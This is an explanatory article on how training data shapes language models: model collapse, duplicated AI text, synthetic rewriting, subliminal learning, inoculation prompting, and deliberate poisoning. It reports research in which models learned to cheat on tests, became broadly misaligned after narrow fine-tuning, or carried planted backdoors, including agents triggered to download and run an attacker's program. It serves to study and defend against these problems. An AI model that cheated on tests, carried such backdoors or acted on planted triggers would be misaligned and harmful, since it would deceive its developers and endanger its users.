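|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | Mostly or entirely replaced | None | From sampling and imperfect training | Quality and variety fall |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | All kept | None | Random noise, in the theory | Error stays bounded |
| Dohmatob and colleagues | One mixture, no loop | A fixed share | A constant mismatch | Error stops falling |
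| Wang and colleagues | All kept | A fixed share each round | Shrink as the models improve | Error goes to zero, perhaps slowly |

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that deleting all earlier data is unrealistic. Developers have old crawls, and training sets have been growing. Meta used 1.4 trillion tokens for the first Llama model and 15 trillion for the third. A general breakdown of new models therefore looks unlikely, though Schaeffer and colleagues still consider the loss of rare cases a real threat.

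The constant mismatch is harder to dismiss because companies train chatbots towards particular styles and answers, and these patterns won't average out as the web fills with more chatbot text. Human text can have a constant mismatch too. Wang and colleagues show that if the fresh human text always has the same bias, the models converge to the biased distribution.

The web also contains text from many companies' models. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) found in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* that models trained this way can learn concepts missing from their own data, but also become more alike. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) shows theoretically that even a model trained only on synthetic data can avoid collapse if the model that supplied the data learned from stable sources.

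### Copies that look like independent evidence

AI rewriting can also make one source look like many. In *What happens when AI learns from info increasingly shaped by AI itself?*, Kumari gives the example of a website that tests a gadget and publishes a review. A chatbot summarises the review, another site turns the summary into a buying guide, and a third rewrites the guide. A system that later reads these pages finds several sites that agree, although only one person tested the gadget.

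Agreement between sources is stronger evidence when the sources are independent. Suppose a yes-or-no claim is equally likely to be true or false, and each source is right 80% of the time. If three independent sources agree, the odds that they are right are $4^3 = 64$ to 1, or about 98%. If two sources copied the third, the odds are 4 to 1, or 80%, the same as for a single source.

In pretraining, each copy of a claim counts as another example and raises the probability that the model repeats it. A chatbot that always gives its most likely answer makes this worse. If it learns from the 70 wrong and 30 correct pages about lift and writes 100 new ones, all of them will give the equal-transit story. The wrong share rises to 170 pages in 200, or 85%, and another 100 pages would raise it to 90%. Keeping the original data doesn't prevent this. The results on accumulation assume that models sample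 their answers at random, which would leave the expected share at 70%.

Developers remove exact duplicates by comparing the text itself, and they find near-duplicates by looking for shared sequences of words. A paraphrase can escape both checks. Consider these two sentences:

- "Air over the curved top travels farther, so it must speed up."
- "Because the upper surface is longer, the flow above has to move faster."

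The pages make nearly the same false argument but share no two-word sequence. A program that compares meanings could match them, but it would also match reports from two engineers who had measured the same wing separately, and removing one of those reports would discard real evidence. To tell copies from independent confirmations, a developer has to know where each page got its information, which may not be clear from the wording.

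### Rewriting poor text on purpose

Some AI text is in the training data because developers put it there. Vu and colleagues note that Microsoft's Phi models learned partly from synthetic "textbook" material. Developers can also give a model a badly written web page and ask for a clear version with the same facts. This could recover information from pages that a quality filter would discard.

The formula from Dohmatob and colleagues gives a rough idea of the best mixture. Let $e$ be the error from the available real text alone, and add enough synthetic text to make up a share $p$ of the total. The error becomes

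$$e\,(1-p) + p^2c^2, \qquad \text{which is lowest at} \qquad p = \frac{e}{2c^2}$$

(or at the largest possible share, if this is above 1).

| Error from real text alone ($e$) | Mismatch of the synthetic text ($c^2$) | Best synthetic share | Error at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.1 | 20% | 0.036 |
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 50% | 0.030 |
| 0.04 | 0.025 | 80% | 0.024 |
| 0.004 | 0.1 | 2% | 0.00396 |

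A developer with little real text can therefore benefit from a lot of synthetic text, especially if it is accurate, but one with plenty of real text gains almost nothing from it. The numbers in the table are illustrative and apply to linear regression. They were calculated as if every synthetic example were new evidence, but ten rewritten versions of one page mostly contain the same information. The benefit from rewriting is probably smaller than the table indicates when the rewriter only rephrases, and larger when it adds correct knowledge of its own.

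Rewriting a page more clearly doesn't make it more accurate. A faithful rewrite of a page that gives the equal-transit explanation of lift keeps the error, and the better prose may help the page pass a quality filter. Synthetic text is more useful when developers can check it. *SynthSentry* (2026) cites work in which models trained on synthetic data improved with scale as expected when a signal verified the data. A program can run code or check arithmetic, but no similar test exists for most of the web. *SynthSentry* also notes that the proposed remedies for model collapse require developers to control the training loop, know which model wrote the text or have labels.

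### Musk's plan for Grok

In June 2025, Elon Musk said that his company xAI would use its Grok model to rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors, and then retrain on the result.

There is a reasonable case for using a model to correct the training data. A model can compare far more pages than any team of experts. It may be able to explain lift correctly even though most pages get it wrong, in which case it could correct all 70 equal-transit pages at once. It could also check calculations and detect contradictions within a page. The next model would then learn the correct account as the usual one and give it without a special prompt.

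The argument against using Grok to correct training data is that Grok was trained on the same web. If Grok had learned the false equal-transit explanation of lift, it would rewrite the 30 accurate pages to match it and leave the 70 wrong ones alone, raising the wrong share from 70% to 100%. A trusted sample or a source label could then no longer recover the right answer, because no page would contain it.

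Suppose the corrector is right about 95% of topics and makes all the pages on each topic agree with its view. The average page may become more accurate, but on the other 5% of topics every page will be wrong in the same way. The corrector's judgement becomes the trained model's starting assumption, and the new corpus contains no evidence against it. On contested subjects such as politics, whoever instructs the corrector decides what counts as an error.

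These objections are strongest if the rewritten text replaces the original. A developer could keep both versions, tag the rewritten one, and have experts check a random sample of the changes. The developer could also require the corrector to cite outside evidence, such as a measurement, for any change to a factual claim. This would make the project much slower, but the corrections would add information that the old corpus lacked.

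### A habit that spread between models

Generated data can also pass on habits that nobody intended to teach. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors began with GPT-5.1 and grew over later generations of the company's models.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that OpenAI traced ChatGPT's overuse of goblin metaphors to training for its optional "Nerdy" personality, where a reward signal for good answers accidentally favoured them. This personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, nearly 80 times the rate per response elsewhere. The habit still spread to other modes. In remarks quoted in PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from*, OpenAI explains that later training can spread a rewarded habit, especially if developers reuse the outputs for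 fine-tuning or as preference data. This is a general explanation and doesn't establish how much of the goblin habit came through reused text.

OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words from the training data. Mentions of creatures fell sharply in GPT-5.4. But training for GPT-5.5 had started before the company found the cause, so OpenAI had to tell that model in its instructions not to talk about goblins.

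### Traits in unrelated data

A word filter can find goblins, but some traits pass between models without any visible sign in the text. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment:

1. Tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats.
2. Ask it to continue sequences of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982.
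3. Fine-tune a student model on these sequences, which never mention cats.
4. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student sometimes picks up the preference and gives answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B. They did not find it when the teacher and student came from different base models.

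A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Let the teacher's parameters differ from the student's by a small amount Δ, and let the matrix $J$ describe how a small change in parameters changes the model's output on number sequences. The outputs then differ by about $J\Delta$. One small training step to reduce the squared difference moves the student's parameters in the direction $J^\top J\Delta$. To see whether this brings them closer to the teacher's, take the inner product with Δ:

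$$\Delta^\top J^\top J\,\Delta = \lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

Learning the teacher's numbers can't initially move the student's parameters away from the teacher's, and usually moves them closer. Those parameters also affect what the student writes about animals. Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind. It doesn't show how much the student's writing about animals will change, and it doesn't hold when the two models start far apart, because the same numbers then correspond to different changes in their parameters.

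*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* disputes how general the effect is. LoRA makes fine-tuning less expensive by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. If the effect depends on LoRA, developers who train all of a model's parameters may have little to worry about. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outside researchers can't easily check whether LoRA explains the results on its models. The calculation above doesn't settle whether the effect depends on LoRA, since it applies to both kinds of training.

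Filtering by content misses these traits because no single example contains them. The information is in slight preferences for some numbers over others, spread over the whole dataset, and it mainly affects students that started out similar to the teacher. A human reviewer or a judge model would see ordinary numbers and find no mention of cats to delete.

The risk is probably greater in post-training than in pretraining on the web, because developers often fine-tune several versions of one base model and may train one on another's output. Developers can reduce the risk by recording which model generated each dataset and using a teacher model from a different family. That teacher could still pass on habits visible in its text, so they would also need to filter the content.

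## Examples that show unwanted behaviour

Training text can be accurate and still teach a model to behave badly. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 training examples in which a user proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers, such as 32 for 192 and 160, and asks whether it is right. The assistant praises the user, agrees and works through the calculation. The user is right in every example, so checking for factual errors would not remove any of them. But a model trained on these examples also tends to agree with users who are wrong.

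The intended model would do the calculation first and agree only if the user was right. A model that always agrees fits this training set equally well, and agreeing is probably easier to learn than arithmetic. The problem is that the selected examples never show a user making a mistake.

### Narrow examples with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on coding tasks in which the assistant supplied insecure code without being asked to or giving any warning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. A narrow kind of bad example had made the model act against its developers' intentions on many other subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

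Training examples can cause misaligned behaviour without being harmful themselves. In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on statements of unusual taste, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, all of which would have passed a filter for harmful content. They asked it eight open questions on other subjects, 100 times each, and had another model grade the answers. The fine-tuned model gave some misaligned answers, while a model trained on popular tastes gave none.

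Tan and colleagues suggest that the model treats examples of unwanted behaviour as a sign of ill intent and moves away from its usual character as a helpful assistant. This fits Marks and colleagues' proposal that every training example is evidence about which character the assistant is.

### Why diluting the bad examples hides the problem

Real training sets usually contain far more good examples than bad ones. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether this helps by mixing the insecure code with ordinary, helpful chat. When insecure code made up 90% or less of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the eight questions less than 0.4% of the time. They then added a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, that told the model to write its answer as Python text. With this prompt, cutting the insecure code from 90% to 20% of the training data reduced the share of misaligned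 answers only from 25.0% to 22.3%.

The pollution rate for a single topic, ε_c, probably explains much of this. The added chat lowered the overall pollution rate, but almost all the code in the mixture was still insecure. A prompt that looks like a coding task therefore resembles examples that are nearly all bad.

A second experiment shows the same pattern with recipes. Dubiński and colleagues put poisonous ingredients into fish recipes and left the other recipes safe. GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20% poisonous recipes gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

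Developers who test with only the standard questions would conclude that dilution had worked. To find the remaining misalignment, they have to include cues from the training data in their tests, so they need some idea of what the bad examples had in common. Adding good examples from the same subject, such as secure code, should help more than adding general chat, because it lowers ε_c.

### Writing about AI

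Web text also describes how AI systems behave, in news reports, research papers and science fiction, and much of it is about systems that deceive people or seize power. A model that has to write as an AI assistant may use these descriptions as a guide. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by pretraining four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. Every model trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by about 50 billion in midtraining, a later stage of pretraining with longer and better documents. Only the material about AI differed:

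- The unfiltered model got the web text as it was.
- For the filtered model, a list of blocked terms removed discussion of AI and of hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000. This took out about 9% of the pretraining data, which the researchers replaced with repeats of other documents.
- The third model got the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents about AI systems that behave badly, which made up about 1% of its tokens.
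- The fourth got the unfiltered text plus a similar amount about AI systems that behave well in difficult situations.

The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each describing a scenario with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one scenario, the model designs its successor and has to choose between its developers' values and its own. Tice and colleagues based 2,671 of the questions on articles and wrote the synthetic documents about similar scenarios. They based the other 1,503 on textbooks and wrote no documents for them.

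| Model before post-training | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| More text about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| More text about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The unfiltered model chose the misaligned option close to half the time, which is the rate expected from guessing. Extra text about bad behaviour had little effect on the article questions and none on the textbook ones. The best evidence that ordinary writing about AI does harm is therefore the gap between the unfiltered and filtered models. Examples of good behaviour had a much larger effect, which extended to questions with no matching documents.

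All four models then went through the same post-training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned option on 34% of the article questions, and the model with good examples did so on 9%. The model with extra bad examples was less misaligned than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues cite the similar result with 4chan posts as a possible explanation. In that case, models that had seen toxic text were easier to make less toxic.

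Tice and colleagues recommend adding good examples instead of removing discussion of AI risk. Adding examples worked better in their tests, and developers do not have to search a whole corpus for unwanted passages. The added documents also often describe an AI system that considers a harmful action and rejects it. The model trained on filtered data had almost no examples of such a choice to learn from. The researchers would still filter some material, such as details of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which a model could use to avoid detection.

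The good examples can be added late in pretraining. After post-training, a model that had seen them throughout pretraining made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for one that had seen them only in an extra stage at the end, about 1% of its training. This makes the method practical for a base model that a company has already trained. Average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by two to four percentage points, though accuracy on one science test fell from 85% to 74% when the good examples were included throughout pretraining.

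These results are tentative because each model comes from a single training run, and because a model can pick the right option in a questionnaire and still act differently when it has real tools. The good examples also did not protect models against emergent misalignment from later fine-tuning.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Some training examples teach both a useful skill and a bad habit. For instance, developers may want to teach a model to program, but the solutions they have cheat on the tests. Filtering out these examples to remove the habit also removes the skill. Inoculation prompting keeps the examples but changes the request that comes before each one.

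1. The original prompt asks for a Python function that adds up a list of numbers, and gives one test: for 1, 2 and 3, the answer should be 6. The recorded solution ignores the list and always returns 6.
2. The developers add a sentence to the prompt saying that the code "should only work on the provided test case". They leave the solution alone.
3. They fine-tune the model on the altered prompts and the old solutions.
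4. When people use the model, the developers leave the sentence out. They can also add one that asks for a general solution.

With the altered prompt, a function that always returns 6 does what the user asked for. The model can learn Python from this example without also learning to cheat on ordinary requests.

Wichers and colleagues tried this on Qwen 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, training it only on solutions that cheated. With two of the four instructions they tested, the model did better on new problems than it had before training. All four instructions worked better than training on the original prompts and asking for a general solution afterwards.

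The effect can be large in newer models too. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) fine-tuned three models with 27 to 32 billion parameters on the same kind of cheating solutions. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models cheated on 87% to 99% of new problems. With an inoculation instruction and some added clean examples, they cheated on 5% to 6%. The experiment does not show how much of the drop came from the clean examples.

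Wichers and colleagues tested three other settings, and found instructions that reduced the unwanted habit in each.

| Skill in the training data | Unwanted habit | Instruction that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring restaurant reviews | Giving higher scores to reviews that mention ambiance | Reviews in the ambiance category have higher scores |
| Finding greatest common divisors | Agreeing with wrong answers | Behave as if the user's solution is correct |
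| Persuasive replies on Reddit | Insults | Write a very mean reply |

Tan and colleagues worked mostly with GPT-4.1. In their simplest test, all the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. Models trained with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" later answered in English, often in capitals, while those trained with an instruction to use capitals later answered in Spanish with normal capitalization. In another test, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French, and only the Spanish half came with the instruction to speak Spanish. The model then answered new questions in French.

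Adding a single instruction during training, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", also made misaligned answers very rare in models trained on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including the insecure code and the odd tastes. But the models still wrote insecure code when asked to program.

Inoculation may also block traits that no filter can detect. GPT-4.1 named the owl as its favourite animal about 10% of the time. This rose to 25% after training on number sequences written by a model with a preference for owls. Instructions that mentioned owls prevented the increase, even one to hate them, but an instruction to love birds did not. Tan and colleagues regard these results as preliminary.

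### Choosing the instruction

Developers can test an instruction before training by giving it to the model and measuring how often the unwanted behaviour appears. Wichers and colleagues found that the instructions that produced the most unwanted behaviour before training tended to protect best against it afterwards. The correlation was 0.90 for restaurant reviews, 0.69 for insults, and 0.57 for both agreement with wrong answers and cheating on tests (in Mixtral, another open model).

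Their explanation is that the instruction accounts for the behaviour, so training has less to change in the model's defaults. As with wrong labels, an example changes a model less if the model already gives it a high probability. In an appendix, they express this as

$$\text{change in default rate} = k\,(T_{\text{data}} - T_{\text{prompt}}),$$

where $T_{\text{data}}$ is how often the training examples show the behaviour, $T_{\text{prompt}}$ is how often the model shows it under the instruction before training, and $k$ is how much of the change carries over to ordinary prompts.

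Suppose that all the examples cheat, the model cheats 5% of the time by default, and $k$ is 0.9. If the instruction already makes the model cheat 90% of the time, the model has 10 points left to learn, and the default rate rises by 0.9 × 10 = 9 points, to 14%. If the instruction makes it cheat 20% of the time, the model has 80 points left to learn, and the default rate rises by 72 points, to 77%. In a test with GPT-4.1 mini, $k$ was usually close to 1.

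The formula also predicts that if the instruction brings out the wanted behaviour too, the model will learn less of that behaviour from training. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on replies that were both empathetic and playful, with an instruction to be playful. The model did not become more playful by default, but it did not become more empathetic either, probably because playful replies already tend to be warm.

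Tan and colleagues tested the explanation by teaching a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. They then trained it on capitalised Spanish answers with the instruction "You are Bob". This instruction worked about as well as asking for Spanish directly. In a similar test with a character called Alice and German, the instruction worked only if the model had already learned that Alice speaks German. The instruction apparently has to make the behaviour expected.

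Some results don't fit so well. The Qwen 2 model did not cheat under any of the inoculation instructions before training, yet the instructions still protected it. Wichers and colleagues attribute this to the model's poor ability to follow instructions, but then the behaviour should have been just as surprising with the instruction as without it. Africa and Holmes cite work by Riché and Warncke that attributes part of the effect to the use of any fixed prompt during training. A model that always sees the same sentence may learn to behave in the new way only when that sentence is there. This can't be the whole effect, because unrelated instructions, such as one not to write C#, protected much less.

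Small differences in wording also matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" protected against agreeing with wrong answers, but the same sentence with "Respond" instead of "Behave" did much worse. "You are malicious" worked better against emergent misalignment than "You are evil". A developer therefore needs to try several instructions and test the trained models, even after choosing good candidate instructions in advance.

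### How the behaviour comes back

Inoculation works much like a conditioning tag, so the model may still show the behaviour when part of a prompt resembles the training instruction. Tan and colleagues found that models inoculated with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" gave misaligned answers under the prompt "You write secure code". Dubiński and colleagues found that sentences similar in form to the training instruction could trigger misalignment even when they meant the opposite.

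A user who guesses the training instruction can make a model misbehave much more often. In the coding experiment by Africa and Holmes, the three models that cheated on only 5% to 6% of ordinary problems cheated 76% to 81% of the time when prompted with the training instruction or close variants of it. Before fine-tuning, one of the three had cheated even more often under these prompts, but the other two had cheated only 32% and 40% of the time.

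The method has other limits:

- The developers must know the unwanted behaviour in advance and be able to describe it.
- Longer training can weaken the protection.
- In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation made the model more willing to follow requests for the unwanted behaviour.
- In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, it gives only partial protection against cheating, according to work by Wong and colleagues that Africa and Holmes cite.

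### Clean examples and secret words

Showing the model good behaviour without the instruction can reduce these problems. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) assume that developers can identify a few examples that show the skill without the bad habit. They put varied ordinary prompts before these clean examples and the inoculation instruction before all the others. They also repeat the clean examples, which are 5% of the data, until they make up 25% of the training.

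In six tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour under unrelated prompts more than inoculating every example did, and on average it kept more of the wanted behaviour. Repeating a clean 5% of the examples worked about as well as having 25% or 50% clean examples without repetition. Sorting bad examples in with the clean ones did substantial damage, while the opposite mistake did little, so it is safer to treat an example as bad when unsure.

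The behaviour still appears when someone instructs the model to show it. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced some of the bad answers under the instruction with good ones, the behaviour under the instruction fell roughly in proportion. They also trained models to show the behaviour only when the instruction came with a password, which a company could delete from users' messages. Africa and Holmes later found that variants of a password could bring the behaviour back.

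Africa and Holmes propose adding a new token that nobody can type to the model's vocabulary. They keep the rest of the model fixed while they teach it what the token means, using about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the unwanted behaviour. They then fine-tune the model with this token in place of the English instruction, again with clean examples mixed in, and delete the token before release.

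After one model was trained on reckless advice about extreme sports by the method of Dymkiewicz and colleagues, typing the English instruction made 32% of its answers misaligned. With the new token, the figure was 0.1%. But elsewhere, one of the three models lost part of the useful behaviour. In the greatest common divisor task, another model agreed with wrong answers unprompted 27% of the time, compared with 30% after ordinary training and 18% with an English instruction.

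The token hides the unwanted behaviour without deleting it, since the behaviour returns when developers put the token back. This could be useful for knowledge that a company wants to reserve for trusted users, but it makes the method unsuitable for models whose weights anybody can download and search. Another method, by Ward and colleagues, sends what the model learns from bad examples into separate parameters, which developers then delete. In the comparison by Africa and Holmes, this method usually suppressed the unwanted behaviour better than the token did, but often lost more of the useful behaviour. On the extreme-sports task, one model kept the useful behaviour in 13% of its answers with Ward and colleagues' method and in 89% with the new token.

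Researchers have started to use similar tokens outside ordinary fine-tuning. Africa and Holmes cite a method by Lee and colleagues that attaches a marker token to knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses. They also cite O'Brien and colleagues, who used new tokens during midtraining to quarantine unwanted behaviour. Related cues in a prompt could still reactivate that behaviour, and the method worked less well than plain inoculation prompting.

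### Use in Anthropic's models

Anthropic has used inoculation prompting to train at least two of its models. Africa and Holmes, citing the company's risk reports, write that it used the method in high-risk parts of the training of Claude Opus 4.6, and as a backup measure against the spread of misaligned behaviour in Claude Mythos Preview.

The laboratory results probably overstate the risk of hidden triggers in such models. Most of the experiments trained models on answers written by another model or a person, whereas production training probably relies more on the model's own answers and includes its written reasoning. When Dubiński and colleagues imitated these conditions in fine-tuning, misalignment under prompts similar to the training instruction became less common but did not disappear. A company that uses the method should therefore also test its models with such prompts, including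 ones that ask for good behaviour.

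## Deliberately poisoned documents

Most bad text gets onto the web for reasons unrelated to language models, but someone who wants to change a model will choose errors that pass the developers' filters and are easy for a model to learn.

Ordinary filters offer little protection against deliberate poisoning. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, put short adversarial passages into copies of archived web pages and ran them through the filters of a recent public pipeline. The filters kept 5.5% of these pages, compared with 7.2% of similar pages with their original text. Because the filters removed nearly all of both, the ratio of poisoned to similar clean text fell by only about a quarter, a difference that Graf and colleagues did not consider significant.

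### How many documents a backdoor takes

Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control some percentage of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters and trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents placed at random positions. These documents were too rare for a random sample to find. They were meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

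They measured the attack's success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, and counted an increase of 50 as clearly visible damage. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 by the end of training at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

| Parameters | Usual training tokens for this size | 250 documents as a share of the tokens |
|---|---|---|
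| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

A percentage is therefore the wrong measure of this danger. A developer who tested only the smallest model might conclude that an attacker needs 0.0035% of the data. For the largest model, that percentage would be about 5,400 documents, more than 20 times the number that was enough.

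The pollution rate for a single topic, ε_c, may explain why. Almost no clean document contains the trigger, so ε_c stays close to 1 for the trigger however much clean text the developer adds. But a false claim about a familiar subject is diluted by what other people have written about it. If 10,000 genuine pages explain lift, 250 planted ones make up 2.4% of the total.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. The backdoor's success depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had seen. The pattern also held in fine-tuning. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 90 planted examples gave a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

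Percentages do matter for a general loss of quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on data with random poison and measured the relative increase Δ in their perplexity on clean text. It roughly followed

$$\Delta \approx C\,\epsilon^{a},$$

so diluting the poison reduces this kind of damage. A standard smooth theory would make the exponent $a$ equal to 2, but the measured exponents were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time. In a simplified regression model, where a number $q$ describes how rare the extreme examples are, Halder and colleagues derive an exponent of $q/(q+2)$ when the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, and $2 - 2/q$ when examples are far more plentiful. With $q = 3$, cutting the poison to a tenth would reduce the damage about 4-fold in the first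 case and 22-fold in the second.

The 250-document result is narrower than its publicity sometimes suggests. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the experiment planted only a backdoor that produces gibberish, in models much smaller than frontier models, and does not prove that 250 documents could plant a complex behaviour. Souly and colleagues also leave open whether complex behaviours need more examples and whether such backdoors survive realistic post-training.

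### What later training removes

In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, while training aimed at the behaviour worked much faster. About 100 German questions with English answers reduced the backdoor's success in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 brought it almost to zero in Pythia. These examples did not contain the trigger, but writing them required knowing that the unwanted behaviour was a switch to German, so a developer who does not suspect a particular behaviour can't write such examples.

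General post-training is less reliable. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, poisoned 0.1% of the training data for models with up to 7 billion parameters, then trained the models to be helpful and harmless. They tried four planted behaviours:

- gibberish after a trigger
- repetition of a private prompt after a trigger
- compliance with harmful requests after a trigger
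- a preference for one product, or for a false fact, without any trigger.

Every poisoned behaviour except compliance with harmful requests survived safety training. That may be because safety training directly teaches the model to refuse such requests but doesn't show it what to do after an unknown trigger. The gibberish output survived even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned.

The most worrying recent result concerns agents, which are models that run commands on a computer. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then put the models through three stages of clean post-training, including reinforcement learning. The poison was designed to make the models run a command that downloads and executes an attacker's program. They compared a trigger that occurs naturally in some users' requests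 with a rare string inside background text. The table shows the share of prompts on which the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts.

| Parameters | Ordinary trigger | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without the trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. Their benchmark scores also matched those of clean models, so standard tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

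Hu and colleagues also tried the rare trigger with only 2,500 planted documents, 0.0005% of the data, in the 4-billion-parameter model. The agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. Those documents contain about as much poisoned text as the 250-document experiment used, so a complex action that has to survive post-training seems much harder to plant than gibberish. The exact figure is unreliable because it comes from a single run, and a run with 20 times as much poison gave only 0.8%.

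Larger models may not always be more vulnerable. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. This result doesn't directly conflict with the agent experiment, because the preference had no trigger and the models were smaller than most of those in that experiment. But the two results together are a reason not to extrapolate either trend to models a hundred times larger.

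### False medical claims

An attacker can also plant false claims that affect everyone who asks about a subject. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. The resulting models made harmful medical errors more often, but did as well as clean models on the usual medical benchmarks.

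Alber and colleagues proposed checking the model's answers instead of its training data. A program extracts the medical claims from an answer and flags those that do not match any relation in a knowledge graph, a database of relations such as which drugs treat which diseases. This caught 91.9% of harmful passages. The reported F1 score of 85.7%, which combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are correct, implies that about one flag in five was a false alarm.

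The graph supplies outside information, much like a trusted sample, so the check works even if nobody knows how the error got into the model. But experts must have already written down the correct relations, and few subjects have a database as complete as medicine's. The check would also flag a true claim that is too new to be in the graph.

### Propaganda written for models

Some people already seem to be trying to influence models through the web. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, a French government agency exposed a network of more than 190 pro-Russian websites in 2024. The network, now usually called Pravda, published over 3.6 million articles that year. Investigators think its main purpose is to get these articles into training data, since its operators appear to have little interest in human readers.

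*TildeOpen LLM* also cites a 2025 audit in which ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their responses. The claims may not have come from training data, because many chatbots search the web before they answer. A company can stop its chatbot from citing a site by blocking that site in the search results, but that doesn't change what the model learned in training.

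*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, looked for evidence in the training data. It found about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. DFRLab could not test whether models had learned from these pages because its test model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023.

It therefore used older propaganda. Given the opening sentence of a 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, Llama reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But Llama did not reproduce text from another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites. Meta may have filtered those pages out, or Llama may have been trained on them without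 memorising them.

DFRLab concludes that training data have "already been compromised" and that Pravda will almost certainly skew future answers. The evidence shows only that propaganda reaches the archive and that a model can memorise it. A model that continues an RT article in RT's words is doing what it was pretrained to do, and may still answer a direct question about the laboratories accurately. DFRLab also writes that only a full retraining can repair a poisoned model, but in experiments by Souly and colleagues, training on a few thousand examples almost removed one backdoor.

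The strongest reason for concern is the pollution rate within a single topic. Even all 40,000 pages would make up only 0.002% of a monthly crawl of about 2 billion pages. But if 200 of them repeated a claim that only 50 other pages discussed, those 200 would make up 80% of the pages on that claim. Propaganda is therefore more likely to work on obscure subjects, and in languages with little other text, than on a war that thousands of journalists cover. To settle the dispute, researchers could train the same model with and without the network's pages and compare the two versions' answers to ordinary questions.

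### Records of where documents came from

Developers can exclude a suspicious source only if they know which documents came from it. A provenance record lists each document's origin, the date of collection and any later changes. If developers find a poisoned document, they can use the record to identify the other documents from the same source. The TildeOpen developers filtered their training data by origin, removing websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network.

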